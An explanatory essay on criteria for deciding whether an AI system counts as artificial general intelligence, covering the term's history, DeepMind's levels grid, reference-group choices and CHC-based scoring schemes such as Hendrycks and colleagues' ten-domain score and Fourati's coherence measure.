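# How to decide whether an AI system counts as artificial general intelligence

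## What is AGI, and when does it matter whether a system counts as one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of ability of a human being. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that tests AI systems, defines it in the common way, as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. This definition doesn't specify which people or which tasks count. Researchers and companies have specified these differently, so the same system can be an AGI under one serious definition but not another.

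People usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, meaning a system that does one job, or a fixed set of jobs, perhaps far better than any person. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes and criticises the standard ranking, in which narrow AI comes lowest, AGI is at about the human level, and superintelligence exceeds people in practically every domain.

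A single ranking of AI systems hides the difference between generality, meaning the breadth of tasks a system can do, and how well it does those tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes this point in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate, but he considers them already general because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

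### Where the term came from

Researchers aimed for general ability long before they called it AGI. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) collects some early statements of this aim. In 1955 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", proposed a summer workshop based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Three years later Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that machines would soon handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

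The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud was worried about arms races between states that could automate their factories and armies. He set three conditions for advanced artificial general intelligence. The system must at least match the brain's complexity and speed, it must be able to learn general knowledge and reason with it, and people must be able to use it in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included managing a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. He added that such systems need not resemble the brain or be conscious, since what mattered to him was whether they could replace people in the work.

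Almost nobody picked up the phrase. It spread after it was coined a second time, independently, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounts first-hand in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002, he and fellow researcher Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to machine intelligence under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The editors had reasons to avoid "strong AI", the phrase that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude to the builders of systems like Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Legg's phrase also recalled the "g factor", the general mental ability that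 IQ tests aim to measure. Goertzel was never entirely happy with the phrase. He concedes that no real intelligence is totally general, though some are more general than others.

The book *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) presented AGI as the name for a previously unnamed body of work that, unlike ordinary AI research, tried to engineer general intelligence in the short term. A 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, led to the first full conference in Memphis in 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel said the workshop brought out researchers who had been hiding their interest in AGI for fear of damaging their reputations.

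The term "artificial general intelligence" was partly a criticism of other AI research. In Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains it as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, which some researchers thought had distracted the field from its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative, used to dismiss anyone with a more limited aim as frivolous. Work on several of those limited aims, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance the field as a whole.

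Companies then adopted the term. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI by economically valuable work. By 2025, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), investors were funding OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion, with AGI research as the stated purpose. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) put the combined value of the leading companies that say they are racing toward AGI at more than $1 trillion. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes an "illusion of consensus" in which people wrongly assume they share a meaning of the word because it has become so familiar.

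The meaning of AGI has changed over time. Mitchell recalls that early definitions covered physical work, but this part was dropped as robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and AGI came to mean roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Agüera y Arcas has noticed a drift in the other direction, with many people now saying "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or consciousness. These changes did not do much harm while AGI was only a research goal, because researchers can work toward a goal without agreeing on exactly what would count as reaching it. A contract or regulation that uses the term needs a clear criterion for whether a system qualifies.

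### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and indicators

A criterion is a property that someone uses to decide whether a system is an AGI, such as a score on a test or the ability to work without supervision. Before asking whether a system meets a criterion, it helps to know what would follow if it did.

A property is *necessary* if every AGI must have it, and *sufficient* if any system that has it is an AGI. Gubrud's definition makes each of its three conditions necessary and the three together sufficient. Both claims can be disputed. Suppose a system could run the mine and plan the battle on machinery far simpler than a brain. It would fail Gubrud's first condition, but it would be odd to deny that it was an AGI for that reason, which suggests that brain-like complexity is not necessary.

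Most of the evidence that people actually cite is weaker than this. An *indicator* is a property that makes it more probable that a system is an AGI without settling the question. Its strength depends on a ratio:

P(system has the property | it is an AGI) ÷ P(system has the property | it is not)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that nine in ten AGIs would pass a certain test and one in ten other systems would. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is an AGI by nine, which raises a one-in-four chance to three in four. If other systems pass just as often as AGIs, a pass provides no evidence. The makers of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts systems into unfamiliar interactive puzzles, describe it as an indicator. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes their caution that even exhausting the test would not prove that a system is an AGI.

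People have long disputed whether behaviour could ever be enough to count a system as intelligent, and the question came up again in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. We judge other people by their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and they see no reason to treat machines differently. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the essay on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, would produce all the right behaviour and have no intelligence at all.

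The objection works against the claim that behaviour is strictly sufficient for intelligence, since one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute that. It is much weaker against the claim that behaviour is an indicator of intelligence. Nobody could build the table, which Maudlin accepts might have to be larger than the visible universe, so it hardly affects the odds that a real system with the right behaviour is intelligent. Maudlin replies that language models have now shown that an unintelligent system of practical size can give mostly good answers, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. He is more convincing when he says that the inference from behaviour draws on background knowledge, since we know a lot about how humans come to say clever things and rather less about how machines do. Chen and colleagues argue from an accumulation of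 evidence rather than from any one test, which is the right way to argue from indicators.

### Two checks on a criterion

Two quick checks expose many bad criteria.

If AGI means roughly human ability, it cannot require a property that most people lack. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, the *Nature* essay uses this reasoning to reject perfection and universal mastery as requirements, since no individual human is perfect or can do everything. The same reasoning rules out requiring revolutionary scientific discoveries.

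A property is not sufficient for general intelligence if a plainly narrow system could have it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but has no general intelligence. The same applies to famous or difficult abilities. Playing chess well once seemed to be among the highest achievements of human thought, but Deep Blue did it without being able to do anything else.

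Both checks can only rule out a criterion. Every healthy adult might have some property that has nothing to do with intelligence, so passing the first check does not show that a property is necessary. A property also isn't shown to be sufficient just because no known narrow system has it, since someone may build one later that does.

The first check also assumes that general intelligence exists, which not everyone accepts. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing, artificial or natural, because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. Gopnik may well be right about minds, but one can still ask whether a machine can do about the same range of things as a person without assuming that a single faculty underlies that range.

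A harder problem is that some definitions were never meant to describe what an individual person can do. Gubrud wanted systems usable in almost any phase of industry or war, and no one person can run a mine, fly an aircraft and analyse intelligence data. His third condition therefore fails the first check if a single system has to do all of this work. It could also mean that some system of this kind could fill each post, which would describe something closer to a workforce. A criterion that fails the check can still be useful, because the failure may show that the author was describing something more capable than a human-level system.

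### Two kinds of doubt, and two kinds of mistake

People may disagree about whether a system is an AGI for different reasons. One reason is that they are unsure what the system can do. Mitchell points out that when a model does well on the bar exam, we cannot tell from the score alone whether it has flexible ability or is repeating material from its training data. A human with the same score could probably do related tasks, but the model might not be able to. Further testing can settle this, for instance with problems that the model cannot have seen.

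The other kind concerns which definition to apply. In 2023, Microsoft researchers announced that they had seen "sparks" of AGI in the language model GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), the two sides in the debate over this claim largely agreed on what the model had done. They disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, and more testing could not have settled that. An operational definition, which names the test and the pass mark, would help, but it binds only the people who accept it.

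Doubts about the definition of AGI and doubts about the evidence both appear in forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research institute RAND, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changing the target moved the date by 69 years. They also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Forecasting is harder than judging a system that already exists, so the size of this disagreement is not a guide to how much people would disagree about an existing system. Here, a borderline system is one that meets some serious definitions of AGI and not others, or one for which the evidence leaves the answer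 unclear.

A *false positive* classifies a system as an AGI when it is not one, and a *false negative* fails to classify a system as an AGI when it is. Both terms presuppose a definition of AGI, so two parties with different definitions can each accuse the other of a mistake about the same system even if they agree on the facts. How bad each kind of mistake is depends on the purpose of the classification. Aguilera Briones observes that a rule meant to trigger protective action early can reasonably tolerate false positives that a public standard for judging companies' claims could not.

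### What hangs on the verdict

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a system counts as AGI. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system needs its error rates, and Aguilera Briones accepts that research on how an AI system behaves and what risks it poses can proceed without the label. The label matters when somebody has tied a consequence to it. Microsoft and OpenAI did so in a contract that made some of their rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under their safety frameworks, companies hold back deployment or add safeguards when a system reaches a set level of ability, so they face the same problem of judging whether it has. Some government strategies refer to AGI, and Mitchell warns that a different definition could change how they apply. Planners, the main audience for Sarma and colleagues, have to decide how much to prepare, and when, before the experts agree. Public claims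 can also move investment and opinion without any formal rule. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society found that neither had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

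## How well must a system perform, at how many tasks, and compared with whom?

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out a grid that rates AI systems on their performance compared with people and on their generality, measured by the range of tasks on which they reach a given standard. The grid was the work of researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who had suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" two decades before. Huang and Brockman could have cited one of its rows when they said, three years later, that AGI had arrived.

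The grid is based on six principles, which the group drew from nine earlier definitions. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or resemble a brain. It should require performance as well as generality. It should cover cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as knowing when to ask for help, with physical skills as a bonus. Showing that a system can do the tasks should be enough, because requiring deployment could exclude a capable system for legal or ethical reasons. The test tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score. Finally, a definition should mark stages on the way to AGI, as the car industry does with its levels of driving automation.

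| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
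| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be superintelligence) |

To earn a rating in the general column, a system must meet that rating's standard on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the models "Emerging AGI" overall.

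Earlier definitions of AGI fall in different rows. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which fits best with Exceptional AGI, while several academic definitions fit with Competent AGI. Two people can therefore agree on which row a system belongs in and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

### The choices that the grid leaves open

Morris and colleagues did not turn the grid into a test. They left open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people can't do everything either. With these blanks filled in, the rule would look like this:

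(tasks on which the system reaches the pass mark) ÷ (all tasks on the list) ≥ required share

The pass mark is a percentile within some reference group. Whether a system passes depends heavily on the reference group, the list of tasks and the share of those tasks it must pass. In an invented example, a system attempts ten tasks, and testers rank its results twice, once among all adults and once among people who do that kind of task for a living.

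| Task | Percentile among all adults | Percentile among specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter from Polish | 99 | 60 |
| Solving algebra problems | 98 | 65 |
| Writing a short program | 98 | 55 |
| Summarising a long report | 95 | 70 |
| Suggesting a diagnosis from a patient's notes | 97 | 45 |
| Drafting a lease | 96 | 40 |
| Preparing a tax return | 90 | 35 |
| Organising an office move over three weeks | 60 | 10 |
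| Bargaining with a dishonest supplier | 55 | 15 |
| Planning a route from a floor plan | 30 | 5 |

Suppose a system counts as an AGI if it reaches the 50th percentile on more than half of ten tasks. If it reaches that mark on nine tasks when compared with all adults but on only four when compared with specialists, the same work makes it an AGI by the first comparison and not by the second.

Changing the share of tasks the system must pass can also reverse the verdict. If it must pass every task, it doesn't qualify even when compared with all adults, because it fails the floor plan task.

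The list of tasks is the easiest of the three to overlook. If we add translation from Czech, Greek and Dutch, and the system does each as well as it does Polish, it passes seven of thirteen tasks against specialists, which is a majority. Each new task is a reasonable test of ability, but the choice of tasks also determines how much each ability counts. Counting four languages as four tasks and a three-week office move as one treats languages as more important. A required share of tasks, such as 90%, therefore means little until the list is fixed.

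### Who is a "skilled adult"?

The percentiles in the grid refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues would compare a system with people who are literate and fluent in English. This group falls between the two columns of the example. A student with two years of Polish can translate a letter better than 99% of all adults, but would rank low among people who know Polish and lower still among professional translators.

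In *Do we already have AGI?*, a review from early 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd uses a more demanding sense of "skilled". He argues that beating randomly chosen people isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists.

Todd concluded that AGI had not arrived. He found the models of that time superhuman at reading and recalling text. They matched experts at coding tasks lasting several hours and at mathematical and scientific questions with known answers. But they were worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They often failed at simple web navigation and coped badly with people trying to cheat them. They were also weaker than human experts at original research and leading a company.

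This verdict depends partly on who counts as a "skilled adult". Few people have ever done original research or led a company, so a model that is mediocre at both may still outperform most adults. Those two weaknesses count against it only in a comparison with specialists. The trouble with the bathroom counts against it in either comparison, since most adults can deal with a contractor. Compared with all adults, the models of early 2026 might well have passed most of the tasks on a long list. A rule that required only "most" would then have changed Todd's answer from no to yes, but a rule that required nearly all of them would not have.

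The choice of reference group matters most for rare skills, such as advanced mathematics and foreign languages, and language models do best at these. Because most adults lack these skills, comparing models with all adults makes them look more capable than comparing them with people who have the skills.

Newer models have since replaced the ones Todd reviewed, and some of the gaps he listed may have closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd admitted that progress had exceeded his March 2025 forecasts. That autumn, the directors of Google DeepMind's new think tank, the DeepMind Institute, considered AGI close but said that the technology still lacked consistency and creativity, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion* (2026).

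Using specialists as the reference group, however, means comparing the system with translators on one task, accountants on another and doctors on a third. No single person reaches the median of all these professions. If AGI means roughly human ability, matching specialists across most tasks cannot be a necessary condition, because every human would fail it. It is much more plausible as a sufficient condition, provided that the list of tasks is broad. Competent AGI has a milder form of the same problem, since most people lack most of the skills on a long list.

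The comparison also depends on which tools people are allowed to use. A commenter on Todd's review points out that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with mathematical software. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in the comparison may use such tools, and suggest that it depends on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for instance, one would compare it with drivers who have modern safety aids, because they are the realistic alternative. A system's rating can also depend on how skilled its users are. Morris and colleagues put DALL-E 2 at Expert level for the pictures it could produce, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best work.

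Intelligence can be defined without reference to humans. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined it as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. Hutter also described an ideal agent, AIXI, that would make the best possible decisions in any environment a computer could simulate. But no computer can run AIXI, and a scale with AIXI at the top has no obvious point at which AGI begins. Todd accepts that any line is ultimately arbitrary but finds the human level the natural place to draw it. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is itself "an arbitrary point".

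### Generality comes in degrees

The grid has five levels of AI performance but only two columns for generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think this is too coarse. Generality comes in degrees, they argue, and anyone who wants to forecast the impact of an AI agent needs to know how general it is. They propose five levels, above a zero for systems that can't do any task:

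- G.1: the agent masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer its ability even to closely related ones.
- G.2: it masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: it works across several domains that call on different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity.
- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do the full range of human cognitive tasks.

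They place AlphaGo at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving cars at G.2. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at G.3.

This is a fair criticism of the two columns. A car that handles every part of driving is more general than a program that only plays Go, but both count as narrow in the grid. The criticism applies less to the definition behind the columns, since a range of tasks can already be larger or smaller.

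The five levels also leave choices open. An agent reaches G.4 when it can "successfully operate" in most domains, but someone still has to decide what counts as success, whom to compare the agent with, and how to divide human thought into domains. G.3 is also broad, ranging from a handful of domains up to half of them. People writing a contract that requires a yes-or-no answer would still have to choose a level, though the levels would make that choice explicit.

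### Legg's minimal AGI

Legg's own definition compares a system with ordinary people. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, "possibly more". He has since divided the idea into stages, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. *Minimal AGI* can do the mental work that most people can ordinarily do. *Full AGI* can do everything that human minds can do, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Superintelligence goes beyond full AGI.

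Under his test for minimal AGI, a system must first pass a broad suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for a weak point, and the system qualifies only if they fail to find one.

Legg therefore combines an easy reference group with a very strict requirement for the share of tasks a system must pass. The invented system would outrank most adults on nine of its ten tasks and still fail his test, because testers searching for a weakness would find the floor-plan task. The search also partly solves the problem of the list, since testers aren't limited to a fixed set of tasks. Morris and colleagues similarly say that one can show a system is not an AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't.

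Taken literally, however, the search would also disqualify people. A determined team with months to test any one person would surely find something that most adults can do and that person can't, such as reading a map or remembering faces. To keep the standard at the human level, the testers would have to allow a system about as many gaps as a typical person has, and nobody knows how many that is.

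The Decoder reports that Legg has given minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years later. He evidently did not think any system had reached minimal AGI when he made the forecast.

### Did AGI arrive with language models?

Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig set a much lower standard. In a 2023 essay, they argued that existing language models were already AGIs, because generality is the key property and the models had it. The models could discuss almost any topic in many languages and could pick up a new task from a few examples or none. They also did things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

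Agüera y Arcas explained to Musser why a system trained only to predict the next word should be so general. Predicting text well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, so he suspects that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it makes everything else possible. In language models, he says, linguistic ability and reasoning are not cleanly separated, whereas people who lose their language through brain damage can still play chess or compose music.

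Morris and colleagues reply that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet general in the sense that matters. They are right that breadth alone can't be sufficient, because a program could attempt every request in every field and give only poor guesses. But they called the models of 2023 "Emerging AGI", so they and Agüera y Arcas differ mainly over whether models at that level should be called AGI without the word "Emerging".

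Goertzel complains that the much stronger Astra lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, but faster. This is a rather weak objection to the claim that Astra has human-level ability, since most people can't do anything he couldn't do either.

The *Nature* essay by Chen and colleagues avoids the problem of poor guesses by asking for depth as well as breadth. Johnson reports that they sort the evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty. The lowest tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. For this tier, their university could cite an experiment in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they identified actual humans as human. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier, which they do not consider necessary, requires revolutionary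 discoveries. In February 2026 they considered the lower two tiers met.

Mitchell's warning about bar exam scores applies to these tiers too. By Todd's account, the models of early 2026 excelled at things few people can do and failed at things most people can, so a high tier was weaker evidence of everyday ability than it would have been for a person. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro similarly argue that people who claim AGI is here confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

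Other critics object to judging by behaviour at all. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the essay's claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind is a matter of what a system does. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we can explain what language models do as statistical prediction of text. He says that establishing AGI would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain.

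This requirement is too strict. A machine's mechanism accounts for everything it does, so no machine that we understood completely could ever qualify, although Vannacci says he does not think AGI is impossible in principle. We can also know that a model predicts text without knowing how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, says that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

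*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, also objects that the essay shifts from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Even a highly intelligent person may be unable to do most jobs if severe amnesia keeps them from remembering last week's plans. A few gaps of this kind need not matter much if the question is whether language models have general intelligence, and there Chen and colleagues have a good case. But if the question is whether a system can do most of what people can do, which is what DeepMind's grid measures, each gap counts as a failed task.

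## Can tests of human thinking be turned into an AGI score?

Psychologists who write intelligence tests have the same problem as anyone who uses DeepMind's grid. People can do far more mental tasks than a test can include. So psychologists look for a small number of abilities that explain performance on many tasks, and test those.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, applied the same method to machines. They define an AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They turn this into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. The 33 people behind the definition include Gary Marcus, who has argued that announcements of AGI are premature, and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in measuring human abilities.

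### From IQ tests to ten domains

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. If people who recall lists of words well also tend to recall lists of digits well, an analyst can infer that both tests draw on a common ability. A century of such analyses has produced a hierarchy with three levels, which Fourati (2025) summarises in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. The top level is a single general factor, *g*. The middle level contains broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed, and the bottom level contains dozens of narrow ones. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues consider CHC the best-supported model of human intelligence, though they also refer readers to published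 criticism of it.

They derive ten domains from the broad abilities and give each of them 10 points.

| Domain | An example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Working out the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
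| On-the-spot reasoning | Fitting a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a short list, then reversing the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Picking out the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
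| Auditory processing | Deciding whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Drawing circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks a system must be able to do and leave graders to use the best tests available at the time. Without a fixed exam, it is harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders can reach different totals for the same model.

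Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. The tasks include summarising the end of a novel the user shared yesterday, repeating a grocery list, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. A language model can refer back to anything in its current conversation, but it starts the next one without that information unless something carries it over. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia.

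Retrieval is a separate domain because a system can store facts and still recall them badly. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency because they could produce ideas and words quickly, but neither earned any of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts. One question used to test for invented facts is about Napoleon's strategy in South Africa, where he never fought.

The 57% score is for a model from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

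### Adding up a jagged profile

GPT-5 is very strong in some areas and very weak in others, which researchers call a jagged profile. It earned 29 of its 57 points in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where training on huge amounts of text helps most.

The total is the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. A system that scores 100% in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage would get a total of 90%, while a system that scores 70% in all ten would get 70%. Yet the first system couldn't remember the next day what it had learned. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example, and for this reason they recommend publishing all ten domain scores along with the total.

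The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. One zero makes the product zero, so the first system now gets 0% and the second still gets 70%.

Both averages belong to a family called the generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p sets how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, where weak domains lower the result even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

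Fourati's coherence-based measure averages the mean over all values of p from −1 to 1, rather than using a single value. For GPT-5, he starts from an older total of 58%. The mean drops to 50% when p is 0.5, to 16% when p is 0, and to about zero when p is −0.5 or lower. The average over the whole range is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

A zero in a profile would normally make its geometric mean zero, but the result here is 16% because Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. The formula breaks down at zero when p is negative. The choice of replacement matters a lot at p = 0, where using one thousandth instead would double the result. It matters much less for the final score, which would still be about 22% with a true zero.

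A more serious weakness is that the measure depends heavily on whether GPT-5's memory score is exactly zero or just very low. Fourati considers an imaginary successor that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean is 61%, only three points higher, but its coherence score is about 55%. Even a memory score of 5% would raise the coherence score from 24% to about 45%. The 24% therefore depends on a difference too small for Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring to show, since 5% of one domain is half a point on the 100-point scale and they report only whole points. They describe storage in current models only as "near 0%".

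Fourati defends the stricter averages by arguing that mental abilities depend on one another. People with poor working memory, for example, tend to reason and learn less well, and in engineering the weakest part often limits the whole machine. He also notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. That is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. The argument about weak parts is better, but how much a weakness matters depends on the task. A system without long-term memory may answer a legal question well but be useless at organising a three-week office move, so no single value of p fits both tasks.

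The choice of average doesn't affect which systems reach the official pass mark of 100%, because every mean in the family equals 100% only when all ten domain scores do. It does affect claims about how close a system is, and it would affect which systems pass if someone lowered the mark. Under a contract that defined AGI as an arithmetic mean of 90%, a system with no long-term memory would qualify if it scored 100% in the other nine domains. Requiring a minimum score in each domain would prevent this without having to settle which average to use.

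### Are equal weights justified?

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth, and accept that other weightings could be reasonable. The weights within the domains are harder to defend. For example, planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly.

The weights also depend on how the domains are divided. Three of the ten domains concern memory, and counting them as one would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 65%. Leaving out speed instead would raise it to 60%. These changes are fairly small compared with the gap between Fourati's 24% and the arithmetic mean, but they could determine whether a system near a pass mark passes.

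CHC theory can't settle how much each ability should count toward an AGI score. It separates abilities according to how people's scores vary, which is a poor guide to how much each ability matters. For example, almost all adults can recall what they did yesterday, so a test of this would hardly distinguish one healthy adult from another, but an AI system that can't do it is missing something important.

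### DeepMind's profile without a total

In March 2026 a team at Google DeepMind that included Legg and Morris proposed a different list. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, argue that earlier attempts left out parts of human thinking and lacked good comparisons with people. They propose ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions
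- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition, or understanding other people and responding appropriately

The last two faculties combine several of the others. Mathematics and general knowledge each have a domain in the 2025 definition but not in this list, which puts factual knowledge under memory. Burnell and colleagues also leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they would still measure it separately. GPT-5 earned 19 of its 57 points in knowledge and mathematics, so an equally weighted total based on this list could be quite different.

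Burnell and colleagues, however, propose a separate result for each faculty instead of a total. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. These tasks should be held out, meaning that the developers keep them private so that no model can train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

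The human sample is an improvement, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify a well-educated adult but give no typical score for one. They say 100% means mastering everything in their tests, which is more than a college degree implies. Many well-educated people would therefore score below 100%, so a system doesn't need 100% to have roughly human ability.

DeepMind's profiles have a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues say that lagging behind people in even one faculty would clearly show that a system "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". If lagging means scoring below the median, most people also lag in at least one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median in all of them. Abilities tend to go together in people, but even with a substantial correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only about one person in eleven would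 do so. A system that scores above the median in all ten therefore has a broader set of strengths than most people. If an AGI is meant to resemble one ordinary person, the minimum in each faculty should be lower, perhaps the level below which people struggle with daily life.

### What the contest produced

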